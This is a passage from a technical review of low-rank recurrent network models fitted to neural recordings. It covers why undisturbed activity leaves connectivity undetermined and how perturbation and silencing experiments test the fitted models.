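With R output vectors and K inputs, ordinary activity constrains each selection vector along at most R + K directions. The context-dependent task has four inputs (two signals and two context cues), so in a rank-one linear surrogate with 512 units, activity would constrain the selection vector along 5 directions and leave the other 507 undetermined.

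Testing the surrogate on held-out conditions does not help, because they combine the same input vectors and so produce activity in the same span. More training doesn't help either, because the gradient with respect to n is a weighted sum of the rate vectors that the surrogate produces. Once m and b have settled in a linear surrogate, n⊥ therefore keeps the value it got from the random starting weights and the early steps of the fit.

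The correlations in the table give a rough idea of how much this matters. For rank-one weights with entries that average about zero, the correlation between two weight matrices is the cosine between their output vectors times the cosine between their selection vectors. In the context-dependent task, the determined parts agree almost perfectly, so nearly all the mismatch comes from the selection vector n, and the true and fitted versions of n must be about 55 degrees apart. For pushes in random directions near rest, the predicted and true readings would then correlate at about 0.57, so the surrogate would explain about a third of the variance in how strongly the network reads a push, despite its R² of 0.91 for trajectories.

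### Two models with the same trajectories

In this example, model A is the three-unit network from earlier, with m = (1, 2, 2) and n = (1.5, 3, −3). Its only input reaches unit 1, so b = (1, 0, 0). Model B has the same m and b but n = (1.5, 0, 0).

Both models have an overlap of 0.5 and n·b/N = 0.5. Units 2 and 3 have equal entries in m and in b, so they always have the same rate in undisturbed activity, and their contributions to the loop in model A cancel. The two models therefore produce exactly the same trajectories for any input signal, whether or not the units are linear. The same is true of n = (1.5, c, −c) for any c.

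If the units are linear and a pulse moves the state at time zero, activity along m peaks at 1.4τ. The table gives the change in each of the three units at that time.

| Pulse | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 up by 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Units 2 and 3 up by 1 | (0, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Unit 2 up by 1 | (0.5, 1.25, 1) | (0, 0.25, 0) |
| Unit 3 up by 1 | (−0.5, −1, −0.75) | (0, 0, 0.25) |

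The models predict the same response to the first two pulses, which stay in the plane of m and b. A pulse to unit 2 alone spreads throughout model A and is larger after 1.4τ than at the start, but in model B it fades without reaching any other unit. Unperturbed data could not distinguish the two models, however much we collected.

### Nonlinear units and maximum entropy

Nonlinear units reduce the ambiguity somewhat. Saturation bends the rates φ(κm + vb) out of the plane, so activity also constrains n along these extra directions. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, point out that LINT's definition of the determined part is therefore exact only for linear units. In their tests, a measure based on that definition did not reliably give the highest similarity scores to networks with matching dynamics. The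 value of 0.63 for delayed match-to-sample may partly reflect this problem.

But nonlinearity doesn't help in the three-unit network, and Kim and colleagues show that large networks have the same problem. They treat each unit's entries in m, n and b, together with a constant bias, as a draw from a probability distribution. In the limit of infinitely many units, the undisturbed dynamics depend only on the average selection weight among units that share the same output weight, input weight and bias, not on the spread around that average. Units 2 and 3 form such a group. Their selection weights average zero, and c sets the spread.

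Kim and colleagues also show that the output and input weights can be recovered, up to a mixing of the output vectors, if the loop activity and the smoothed inputs together vary in all R + K dimensions and no combination of them stays constant in time. An experiment with a constant input does not meet these conditions, and output weights, input weights and biases can then trade off against each other. Recovering their full distribution also requires recording a very large number of neurons.

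The Connector method estimates the average of the selection weights from activity. It then chooses the maximum-entropy distribution with that average and a given covariance S, which is the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. This distribution is Gaussian. The user has to supply S because the recordings do not determine it. Setting S to zero gives model B.

In one test, the true network had four stable states and 1,000 units divided into four groups. LINT reproduced the stable states and the output weights, but its selection weights depended on how the fit was initialised, and clustering them did not reveal the four groups. Connector found the groups when Kim and colleagues gave it the true S. The true S is unknown for their recordings from 240 neurons in rat frontal cortex, and they set S to zero in their main example.

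Connector therefore describes the gap for perturbations precisely but does not narrow it. With this description, one can draw many selection vectors from the distribution, apply the same perturbation to each resulting network and see how far the responses differ. Refitting LINT from different starting weights is a cruder check, and agreement between refits is only weak evidence because small starting weights push all of them towards model B. Kim and colleagues suggest that causal perturbations could help determine S.

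### Noise as a source of small perturbations

Noise could in principle also help distinguish the two models. If every unit receives its own random input, units 2 and 3 will sometimes differ by chance. Activity along m would follow that difference in model A but not in model B. Single-trial recordings could therefore separate the models if the relevant units are recorded together and the noise enters the dynamics, not just the measurements.

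*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) fits low-rank networks with noisy dynamics to neural recordings. The method simulates many noisy trajectories at once, weights each by how well it matches the recording, and repeatedly resamples the better ones. In tests on a simulated oscillating network, it recovered both the dynamics and the level of noise.

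Their model allows noise only within the span of the output vectors. In the three-unit network, such noise always moves units 2 and 3 together, so c stays undetermined and the method in its present form does not narrow the gap. The restriction lets them reduce a large nonlinear network to R equations. Pals and colleagues note that linear networks can handle noise of any shape if one also tracks the selection vectors, which doubles the number of dimensions, but that this does not extend to nonlinear networks. They also expect noise along the output vectors to be a reasonable description of unobserved inputs.

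The rank of a surrogate depends on what the model treats as noise. For a minute of brain-wave recordings from 64 electrodes, Pals and colleagues needed 3 dimensions to match the accuracy that an earlier deterministic method reached with 16. A low fitted rank may therefore mean that the model treated some of the variation as noise.

### Disentangled networks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, address a different ambiguity: the same weights can be split into loops in many ways, so a fit does not show which loops belong together. Their method, called a disentangled network in the first version of the paper, divides the loops into groups and penalises statistical dependence between the groups' activity. On simulated data with two independent groups of three dimensions, it separated the groups much better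 than LINT.

The penalty adds no information about directions that the activity never visits, so it does not narrow the gap. In the simulation, however, all the methods, including LINT, recovered the overall weights with a correlation of about 0.85, compared with 0.39 to 0.57 in the original tests of LINT. Li and colleagues gave each of the 20 simulated units its own random input, which pushes the state in every direction, so the activity depends on every part of each selection vector. This suggests that the kind of input matters more than the fitting method, although the simulated networks also differed in size, rank and dynamics. Li and colleagues included no external inputs when they fitted real recordings.

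### JEDI and the problem of unknown inputs

Networks may also behave differently from one task or trial to the next. To allow for this, *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network that turns a short list of numbers, learned for each trial, into that trial's low-rank weights, so one model can cover many tasks. On a network trained to remember a direction, the model reproduced the activity with an R² of 0.94 and recovered a similar arrangement of resting states.

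None of this constrains n⊥. JEDI fits the same kind of undisturbed trajectories as LINT, and one trial usually explores fewer directions than a whole data set, though sharing information across trials partly compensates. Jamkhandi and colleagues tested robustness by adding noise to the learned numbers that generate the weights, which perturbs the weights rather than the network's state.

JEDI can also introduce an error because its fitted networks receive no external input. In one test, Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a 200-unit network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz. The network's weights were fixed, yet the eigenvalues of the fitted weights spread further along the imaginary axis as the input frequency rose. They count this as a success because the eigenvalues reflect the rhythm of the activity. But the fitted network generates that rhythm internally, while the original network received it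 from outside. The fitted network could therefore mispredict the effect of a perturbation, which could permanently shift the phase of a self-generated rhythm but not that of an external signal.

The same doubt applies to their fits of monkey motor cortex, where the eigenvalues during reaching were close to the edge of stability. Such eigenvalues predict that disturbances fade slowly during a reach, but the disturbances could fade far sooner if inputs from other brain areas drive much of the activity.

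## Testing a fitted model on perturbations it has not seen

A single well-chosen perturbation can distinguish models A and B, even though undisturbed activity cannot. Raising unit 2 and lowering unit 3 by the same amount gives a reading of 2 in model A and zero in model B. A larger model needs the same kind of test, with its predictions made before the responses are measured. Most groups that have run such tests used simulated circuits, where they knew the true weights.

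### Twin networks

Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, describes a 200-unit version of this comparison. Zhang and Tatiana Engel trained one network on a delayed decision task, treated it as the true circuit, and then trained an ensemble of "twins" of the same size to copy its behaviour and the activity of every unit. The twins did this almost perfectly, but their weights varied from twin to twin and were far from the original's. When the original and a twin received the same patterned perturbation, the two networks' trajectories diverged drastically.

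The twins and the original responded in highly consistent ways to one class of perturbations, those aligned with the latent low-rank connectivity they shared. Small circuit models fitted to each network's activity revealed this same connectivity in all of them. We would expect the consistent responses from the algebra for models A and B, because a network that copies the activity must respond correctly to patterns that occur in it. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how quickly the agreement breaks down as perturbations become less aligned with the shared connectivity.

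### The latent circuit model

Langdon and Engel (2025) introduced the small circuit models in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*. They write the activity of all N units as y = Qx, where x is the activity of a few nodes and the columns of Q are orthogonal unit vectors. The nodes influence each other through a small weight matrix w. The fit adjusts Q, w and the input and output weights until the circuit reproduces both the recorded activity and the task's outputs. If the fit succeeds, w should approximately equal QᵀWQ, where W is the full network's weight matrix.

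The test used a 50-unit network trained to make context-dependent decisions about the colour or motion of a stimulus. An eight-node circuit reached an r² of 0.96 on test data. The circuit's weights had a correlation of 0.89 with QᵀWQ, even though the fit used only activity and outputs.

The circuit also predicts how changing the weights will affect behaviour. Changing the connection from node j to node i corresponds to adding a multiple of the rank-one matrix qᵢqⱼᵀ to W, where qᵢ is the i-th column of Q. In the fitted circuit, the node for the motion context inhibits the nodes for colour. Weakening that inhibition should let colour influence choices on motion trials, and it did in the full network. Weakening the connection from the "red" node to the "right choice" node made the network choose right less often on colour trials, again as predicted. These tests concern the direction of an effect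 on behaviour, which is easier to predict than a time course.

Langdon and Engel also stimulated the full network with equal strength along the circuit's motion axis and along the axis from which a linear decoder could best read the motion signal. Stimulation along the circuit's axis shifted the network's decisions, while stimulation along the decoder's axis had little effect. Perturbing a network along a direction that carries information about a stimulus therefore does not necessarily change its output.

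Of 100 fits to the same network from random starting points, the ten best had weights that correlated at 0.98 on average. The variance in latent connectivity across 200 networks trained on the same task was 4.3 times as large as across fits to one network, so a circuit fitted to one network may not accurately describe another.

But the correlation of 0.89 covers only a small part of the 50-by-50 matrix W. In a basis whose first eight directions are the columns of Q, it covers the 64 entries that describe how those eight patterns affect each other. Another 336 entries describe how the remaining 42 directions feed into the eight, and unperturbed activity constrains them poorly. A perturbation outside the latent circuit affects the circuit through those 336 entries.

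### Recording only some of the units

Zhang and Engel's twins copied every unit, but a model fitted to a recording that misses most of a circuit can mispredict the response even to a perturbation along the strongest pattern in the recorded activity. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* by fitting "student" models to a small share of the units in simulated "teacher" networks.

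The first tests used two circuits that add up an input over time. One is a line attractor, in which a single loop with an eigenvalue of almost exactly 1 holds the running total. The other is a feedforward chain, which passes activity from pattern to pattern and has only zero eigenvalues. Models fitted to 5% of the neurons reproduced both recordings very well but made both circuits look like line attractors. In each model, the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next longest.

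Low-rank networks with orthogonal output and selection vectors cause the same error. For a long recording of a linear network driven by noise in all directions, Qian and colleagues derive the student's weights exactly. In the rank-one case, if m and n are spread evenly over the units and their observed parts are also orthogonal, their formula reduces to a single non-zero eigenvalue,

λ̂ = 2s²f(1 − f) / [4 + s²f(2 − f)]

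where f is the share of units observed and s is the strength ‖m‖‖n‖/N. The true eigenvalue is zero, and the student finds it if f = 1. With s = 50 and f = 5%, it finds 0.96 instead. It would therefore predict that a push along the observed part of m lasts for 24τ, when in the true network it fades with time constant τ. Even with half of the units observed, the prediction is 3τ.

The error arises because activity along n drives activity along m, and the recording misses most of the activity along n. Activity along m changes smoothly because its input from n is smooth. A model without access to that input can reproduce the smoothness only by making activity along m sustain itself.

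The student never overestimated the longest time constant when the teacher's weights were symmetric or, more generally, normal. In nonlinear networks with non-normal, low-rank weights, overestimation could push eigenvalues above 1, and students then settled into rhythms or resting states that the teacher did not have. This happened with several common fitting methods, and adding hidden units to the student did not prevent it. Qian and colleagues conclude that claims about attractors need to be tested with direct perturbations, and note that models of macaque motor cortex with unconstrained weights did not readily predict responses to stimulation.

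### When the better fit makes the worse prediction

Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are always active together, on half of all trials. An outside input might activate A on those trials, and A then activates B. Or each area might have its own input, which arrives independently on 29% of trials, and either area can activate the other. Both arrangements produce the same recordings. But if we silence B, A stays active on 50% of trials in the first arrangement and drops to 29% in the second.

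Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, tested this with two simulated circuits, each with two areas, A and B, of 250 spiking neurons. Circuit 1 had no connections from B to A, while circuit 2 had connections both ways. They tuned the circuits until corresponding neurons had almost identical average activity, then fitted networks to 1,000 trials from each. They then simulated optogenetics, in which light drives neurons of a chosen type. Driving the inhibitory neurons in B shuts the area down, and driving the excitatory ones activates it.

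A generic fitted network, with smooth units and unrestricted connections, predicted the effects of perturbations poorly. Shutting down B in this network made area A respond on every trial, whereas in the two true circuits it changed A's response rate by 0 and −3 percentage points. The generic networks mispredicted this change by 48.5 points on average across both circuits and both kinds of light, compared with 7 points for networks with biological constraints. The table gives the distance between fitted and true activity on single trials, where lower is better and ± marks a 95% confidence interval.

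| Fitted network | Circuit 1, undisturbed | Circuit 1, light on B | Circuit 2, undisturbed | Circuit 2, light on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 ± 1.07 | 0.17 | 1.22 ± 0.64 |
| All constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |
| No fixed signs | 0.18 | 0.86 ± 0.23 | 0.18 | 2.21 ± 1.60 |
| Inhibition between areas allowed | 0.20 | 0.54 ± 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.19 ± 0.91 |
| No penalty on links between areas | 0.20 | 1.37 ± 1.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.13 |
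| No spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.46 ± 0.19 |

The generic network fits undisturbed trials best, but its predictions are nearly the worst when light is used to perturb neurons. Most of the improvement over it comes from requiring each neuron to be either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory and limiting inhibitory neurons to connections within their own area. Including spikes in the model made no significant difference.

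Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that these constraints help because they give the immediate effect of the light the right sign. This is probably related to the three-unit example. When the excitatory and inhibitory neurons of an area rise and fall together, ordinary activity determines their joint effect but not their separate effects, as with units 2 and 3. Light on one cell type changes its activity separately from the other's, so the network's response depends on their separate effects.

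The ranking also reversed on recordings from mice that had learned to lick after a whisker moved. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted 1,500 neurons from six cortical areas, then predicted how inactivating one area at a time would change the rate of licking. The generic network fitted undisturbed trials better (a distance of 0.62, compared with 0.76 for the constrained network), but its predictions of the change in licking were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for the constrained network. The improvement was modest, and the constrained network still underestimated the effect of inactivating three of the six areas. The perturbed sessions included only behavioural data, so nobody could check the predicted neural activity.

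None of these networks had a rank limit. Sourmpis and colleagues mention that low-rank connectivity might also improve such predictions, but did not test it.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, found a similar reversal with a much more flexible search. They simulated a larval zebrafish with a known circuit of 36 units and used a language model to write and improve programs that predict the circuit's activity. The best program beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten on test data. But it failed on a visual stimulus left out of the training set. When they pushed the system to a saturated state and let it relax, the program predicted oscillations, while the real circuit's activity decayed. The program had replaced input from an earlier stage of the circuit with feedback among units that are not connected to each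 other in the real circuit.

They then gave the search information about which connections exist, but not about how strong they are. The error in effective connectivity fell more than 30-fold, and the error in the response to a push fell more than fivefold.

### Choosing what to hold out

Holding out random trials is a weak test, because the model may have been fitted to other trials with the same perturbation. Holding out every trial in one perturbation direction is a stricter test, and holding out a whole class of directions is stricter still. The following procedure assumes a surrogate fitted to undisturbed activity, at most a few dozen perturbations, and either a simulated network or a circuit that an experimenter can stimulate.

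1. Fit several surrogates from different starting weights, and fix them before measuring any held-out response. *FlyHack* (2026) raises the same concern about a model of the fly's visual system: a conclusion may depend on which member of a trained ensemble one examines.
2. Find the span of the undisturbed activity. Choose some pushes inside it, including one along each fitted output vector, and some orthogonal to it.
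3. Add the pushes on which the surrogates disagree most. For two linear rank-one models with the same m, the most informative push of a given length points along the difference between their selection vectors. For models A and B, that is unit 2 up and unit 3 down.
4. Give each push a matched control. Shuffling its entries among the same units preserves its length, its sum and the number of units involved, but usually changes how strongly the network reads it.
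5. Use at least two sizes, one half the other, to check that the response is still in the linear range.
6. Repeat the pushes at different moments, such as during a stimulus, during a delay and just before a choice, because the reading depends on the network's state.
7. Define the response as the perturbed run minus an undisturbed run with the same input. In a simulation, use the same noise in both. In an experiment, average over enough trials to estimate the difference and its error.

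*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes a more demanding control. It adds 100 "redundant" units to a trained 100-unit network, some of which have output weights, so they follow the network's memory. Their selection weights are zero, so the low-rank part of the network receives no input from them, but they can still influence the original units through random connections. The control compares stimulating the original units with stimulating the redundant ones, each in a pattern that matches the same memory. These two perturbations would look equally relevant in a recording. If only one of them changes the memory, a lack of connections cannot explain the difference.

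A fitted model should pass if it correctly predicts the response to a perturbation, whether or not perturbations aligned with the low-rank weights have larger effects. Wan and Rosenbaum showed that a stable network with strong low-rank weights may suppress these aligned perturbations.

At least three baselines are useful. Predicting no effect sets the zero point. Pure decay at τ shows how much of the response can be predicted without connections. A full-rank network fitted to the same data shows whether the rank limit helps or hurts. Every model needs access to the input, because otherwise the comparison can be badly misleading. When Lueckmann and colleagues withheld the sensory input from the true zebrafish circuit, its error was higher than the error from predicting the average of past activity.

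### A scoring example with invented numbers

A simple score for the time course is one minus the model's squared error divided by the squared size of the measured response. Perfect predictions score 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0. All the numbers in this example are invented. It has a unit time constant of 10 ms, and the values are the share of each push that remains along its original direction after 10, 20 and 40 ms. (A real test would include every unit.)

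| | Push inside the span | Score | Push outside the span | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 | – | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | – |
| Low-rank surrogate | 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.37, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Full-rank fit | 0.75, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Decay at τ | 0.37, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.37, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.73 |
| No effect | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

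For the inside push, the surrogate's squared error is 0.005 and the squared response is 1.3325, which gives a score of 0.996. For the outside push, the surrogate scores 0.73, the same as pure decay, because it wrongly treats the push as unread. Pooling the two pushes would give a score of 0.92 and hide this failure, so inside and outside pushes need separate scores.

The effect on the output needs its own score, since a model can predict most of the activity correctly and still miss the small part that reaches the readout. Suppose five pushes change the output by 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate predicts 2.0, 1.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. By the same formula, the surrogate scores −0.17, worse than if it had predicted no effect.

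The surrogate's predictions put the five pushes in almost the right order. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists, is 0.90, because the surrogate swaps just the two weakest pushes. Someone could use this model to find which push has the largest effect, but not to choose a safe strength. Halving every prediction would raise the output score to 0.98. A model fitted to a sample of the units may well need such a correction, but the factor has to come from perturbations other than the five in the test.

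With only five pushes, even the rank correlation is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 give a correlation of 0.90 or higher, so a random order would do this well about 4% of the time.

### Fitting to perturbations chosen for the purpose

If undisturbed activity does not fully determine the selection vectors, the fit can include responses to perturbations. Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics*, with recordings of 500 to 700 neurons in mouse motor cortex. They used shaped light to activate specific neurons while a microscope recorded the whole group. Each experiment used 100 stimulation patterns of 10 to 20 randomly chosen neurons, with about 20 trials per pattern.

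In the fitted linear models, each neuron has its own memory and its own response to light, and low-rank matrices couple the neurons. For a recording of 663 neurons, a rank-35 model predicted activity almost as well as a full-rank one. A coupling matrix of that rank has about 45,000 free parameters, compared with about 440,000 at full rank. A gated network did worse, possibly because it is harder to tune.

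Wagenmaker and colleagues then asked which neurons to stimulate next. Once we know the selection vectors, we learn nothing new about the low-rank coupling from stimuli orthogonal to all of them, but we don't know them at the start, so we have to search in all directions. Their method therefore alternates between fitting the model and stimulating neurons. It aims half of the stimuli at the strongest selection directions found so far and spreads the other half over all directions.

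In simulations based on the fitted models, the method needed half to two-thirds as many trials as random or uniform stimulation for three of the data sets. On the real data, the researchers could only change the order in which the model received existing trials. They held out 20 of the 100 patterns and measured the error on those. The method sometimes needed half as many trials as random ordering, and in the worst case it did no better.

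The held-out patterns are a fairly demanding test because the 80 training patterns span at most 80 of the 663 possible directions. For the rest, the model has to rely on ongoing activity and the assumption of low rank. But the held-out patterns are still random groups of neurons, like the training patterns. Much of the response also occurs in the neurons that the light targets, and a model can predict that part without any information about connections. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore also scored how well their models detected responses in untargeted neurons, which is more useful for studying how a perturbation spreads.

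In the published peer review of the mouse study, a reviewer suggested adding perturbed trials to the training data. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that this would probably improve the predictions, but replied that some perturbations must always be held out to measure whether the model generalises. They also had too few perturbed trials per area for both training and testing. With more perturbed trials, one could fit the model to the most informative perturbations and hold out entire directions for the test, including some that are unread according to the fitted model.

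### What a passed test licenses

In a linear network, a model that correctly predicts the responses to several perturbations also predicts the response to any linear combination of them. If the model is correct for 20 independent directions in a 512-unit network, it is therefore correct for the 20-dimensional space they span, but the other 492 dimensions remain untested. Low rank can extend the result to those dimensions only if evidence other than the fit supports the assumption that perturbations along them have no effect through the recurrent weights.

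Random test directions support a different, statistical claim. If a model passes on all 20 pushes drawn at random from a population, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 14% of pushes from that population. However, random pushes barely enter the loop in a large network, so a model with only decay might pass too. The bound also doesn't apply to pushes found by searching the model for the largest predicted effect. Such a search favours directions in which the model overestimates the response, so its best candidates need a fresh test.

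For a fully recorded network, a good fit almost guarantees good predictions for perturbations inside the span, so perturbations outside it provide most of the information. For a brain recording, perturbations inside the span are also informative, because unrecorded units can make a short-lived pattern look self-sustaining. In both cases, the result applies only to the perturbation sizes and network states tested.

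Passing the test also doesn't show that the weights are correct. In circuit 1, the network without spikes predicted the effect of light as well as the spiking one did, although the true circuit spikes. This hardly matters for predicting the effects of perturbations of the kind tested. Silencing is a different kind because it changes the overlaps, so a model that predicts the effects of brief pushes well may still be wrong about the effects of silencing.

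## Predicting the effect of silencing groups of units

Unlike a brief push, silencing changes the network's equation for as long as it lasts. It removes the silenced units' terms from every overlap, and the remaining units settle at new activity levels, where their slopes may differ. The formulas for small pushes don't account for either change, but a similar calculation accounts for both in a rank-one network.

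### The rank-one calculation

With no external input, activity in a rank-one network settles along the output vector, so x = κm, where the single number κ follows

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ nᵢφ(κmᵢ)

Silencing a group holds its rates at zero, which removes its terms from the sum. For small disturbances, the overlap is then

λ′ = (1/N) Σ nᵢmᵢφ′ᵢ, summed over the units still running

where φ′ᵢ is the slope of unit i. N remains the original number of units, because silencing some units does not strengthen the connections between the others.

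Take a network of hyperbolic-tangent units with λ = 1.2 at the zero state. Since λ is above 1, the network can hold either of two opposite patterns along m, which gives it a one-bit memory. Silencing units that carry 30% of the sum leaves λ′ = 0.84. That is too little to hold the memory, so activity along m dies away, in the end with a time constant of about 6τ. (If the units return before noise swamps what is left, the loop restores the same pattern.)

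The effect of silencing a group depends on the sum of its units' terms, mᵢnᵢ, rather than on the number of units. Suppose a network has 100 units, all with mᵢ = 1. Ten have nᵢ = 3.6 and the other ninety have nᵢ = 0.933, so the ten strong units contribute 30% of the total. Silencing those ten erases the memory. Silencing ten weak units instead leaves λ′ = 1.11, and the stored pattern only shrinks, from κ = 0.79 to 0.57. Erasing the memory requires silencing at least six strong units or 22 weak ones.

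Whether the memory can exist depends on the slopes at zero, which are all 1 here. At the stored pattern, saturation has already reduced the intact network's overlap to 0.68. This value describes how fast disturbances around the memory fade and doesn't imply that the network can't hold one. The test at zero is reliable when every remaining product nᵢmᵢ is positive. If some are negative, saturating those units can raise the overlap, so a memory might survive even if λ′ is below 1 at zero.

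Silencing units also removes their terms from n·b/N, through which the network reads an input pattern b, and from the sum over readout weights that produces its output. Silencing a group can therefore leave a memory intact but prevent new information from reaching it.

For higher rank, each entry of the overlap matrix loses the terms contributed by the silenced units. If the random background is substantial, it is safer to delete the silenced units' rows and columns from the full effective connectivity and recompute the eigenvalues. Silencing a randomly chosen share s of a large network shrinks the outlier from λ to about (1 − s)λ and the radius of the bulk from g to g√(1 − s).

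In the rank-one case with fixed slopes, silencing a group of units lowers λ by the sum of their individual terms. The ten units whose silencing would lower λ most are therefore the ten with the largest terms, so there is no need to search every possible group. This shortcut does not work for rank two and above, because the eigenvalues of a matrix are not sums over units.

### Populations and gain

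Ranking units one at a time can miss groups that have different functions. Each unit has one entry in m, one in n and one in each input vector, so it can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per vector. A clustering algorithm can then search these points for populations, which are groups of units whose entries follow different statistical patterns. Beiran and colleagues set the rank and the number of populations independently, so a rank-one network can have several populations.

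With several populations of units, a context cue can change which inputs a network responds to without changing its weights. The cue is a steady extra input that reaches some units more strongly than others. It pushes the strongly driven units into the flat part of φ, where their gain (the slope of φ) is low. These units then contribute almost nothing to the overlaps, much as if they had been silenced, although their rates stay at a fixed non-zero level.

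In an example with invented numbers, half the units (group P) give n an overlap of 1 with the input pattern of signal A, and the other half (group Q) give it an overlap of 1 with the input pattern of signal B. The cue for context A lowers the slopes in Q to 0.2, and the cue for context B lowers those in P to 0.2.

| | Context A: overlap with signal A | Context A: overlap with signal B | Context B: overlap with signal A | Context B: overlap with signal B |
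|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| P silenced | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Q silenced | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With P silenced, the network should still perform well in context B. In context A, only signal B reaches the loop. It arrives weakly, but a network that accumulates evidence may still base its choices on it. The calculation therefore predicts that the network will fail in context A, and that its errors there may reflect signal B.

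### Silencing the same units in a surrogate and its original

Valente and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind. They fitted a rank-one surrogate to the activity of a full-rank network trained on context-dependent decisions, and found two populations of units with strong weights from the context cues. They assigned 100 units to each and the rest to a third population. They then silenced the same units in the surrogate and the original network.

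Silencing either population in the surrogate impaired performance in one context but not the other, and silencing it in the original network had the same effect. Silencing one population made both networks follow signal A regardless of the cue, and silencing the other made them follow signal B. The surrogate was needed to find the two populations because they did not stand out in the original network's weights.

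This is good evidence because the fit used only undisturbed activity, but the case was fairly easy. The original network started training from very weak random weights (g = 0.1), so there was little random background to interfere. The prediction was also about which context would fail, which is easier to predict than how much accuracy would be lost.

Silencing also reveals the hidden part of the selection vector, which undisturbed activity does not determine. Models A and B from the earlier example produce identical undisturbed trajectories, but silencing unit 3 raises the overlap to 2.5 in model A and leaves it at 0.5 in model B. Silencing units 2 and 3 together leaves the overlap at 0.5 in both models, because the two units' hidden contributions cancel.

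The same kind of cancellation makes predictions more accurate for large groups. If the undetermined parts of n vary independently from unit to unit, their total grows only as the square root of the group's size, while the total of the contributions that the units share grows in proportion to the size. The relative error for a group of 100 is then about a tenth of that for one unit. A surrogate may therefore be reliable for groups but not for individual units. This advantage disappears if someone picks the group for its large fitted terms, because that favours units whose terms the fit overestimates.

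Valente and colleagues also silenced units in models they had fitted to recordings from two macaques. The fitted weights had heavy tails, with most entries small and a minority large. In one monkey's model, silencing the 570 small-weight units out of 727 did not significantly affect task performance. The same was true of silencing the 389 small-weight units out of 574 in the other monkey's model. This is less surprising given the rank-one formula, where each term in the overlap is a product of two entries. If the 570 units had entries a fifth as large as those of the other 157 (an assumed figure), they would contribute only 13% of the overlap despite being 78% of the units.

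Valente and colleagues silenced units only in the model, so their result does not show that the monkeys could do without 78% of those neurons. A neuron whose firing rate hardly changes during the task gets a small output weight in such a fit, even if it strongly influences other neurons.

### Population gating in auditory cortex

Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, looked for such populations in recordings from rats. The rats heard sounds that differed in pitch and location, and the context determined which feature mattered. A rank-one network trained on a similar task had the same arrangement of populations and gains as the example above.

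Barbosa and colleagues counted the populations by clustering the units and replacing their weights with random draws that preserved each cluster's statistics. Networks redrawn from fewer than three clusters performed poorly, but those redrawn from three matched the trained network. They found that two of the populations each passed on one stimulus in one context, which they call population gating, while the third showed no such switching.

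Recordings don't directly show a neuron's connections or gain, but in the model, a cue that lowers a unit's gain also raises its firing rate before the sound. Each gating population should therefore fire less before the sound in the context where it passes on its stimulus. Of 130 neurons in auditory cortex, 48 fired less before the sound in the location context, 36 fired less in the pitch context, and 46 showed no significant difference. In both context-dependent groups, activity along the output direction depended on context more than it did in randomly picked groups (p = 0.03 and 0.004). The remaining auditory neurons did not show this effect, and neurons in prefrontal cortex did not show it reliably.

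The groups came from activity before the sound and the test used activity during it, so the method did not guarantee the match, but it is still a correlation. The model implies that silencing the 48 location neurons would impair judgments of location but not of pitch, and only an experiment that silences them could confirm this.

### Choosing units by connectivity or by activity

Experimenters rarely know the connectivity, so they usually choose which neurons to silence by tuning (what a neuron responds to) or by loading (how much it contributes to a principal component). Hawes and Nolan used both criteria, among others, to choose groups of eight units to silence in their simulated agents. In a rank-one network, a unit's tuning and loading both depend on how strongly the loop and the inputs drive it, which its entries in m and b determine. Its contribution to the loop depends on its entry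 in n.

Choosing which units to silence by their output weights works well in a large network with a single Gaussian population of zero mean. The 10% of units with the largest output weights then carry about 44% of the overlap on average, so silencing them lowers λ from 1.2 to 0.67, while silencing a random 10% lowers it only to 1.08. This method can fail when there are several populations, because two units may then have the same output weight and opposite selection weights.

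In *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021) trained networks with two modules, modelled on parietal and prefrontal cortex, to report whether two stimuli belonged to the same category. Some units in the prefrontal module combined the two categories nonlinearly, and inactivating units showed that these were necessary for the decision. Compared with the other prefrontal units, they also received more input from the parietal module, had stronger connections within the prefrontal module and sent more output to the response units. Tuning identified the units needed for the decision because units with that tuning also had these stronger connections.

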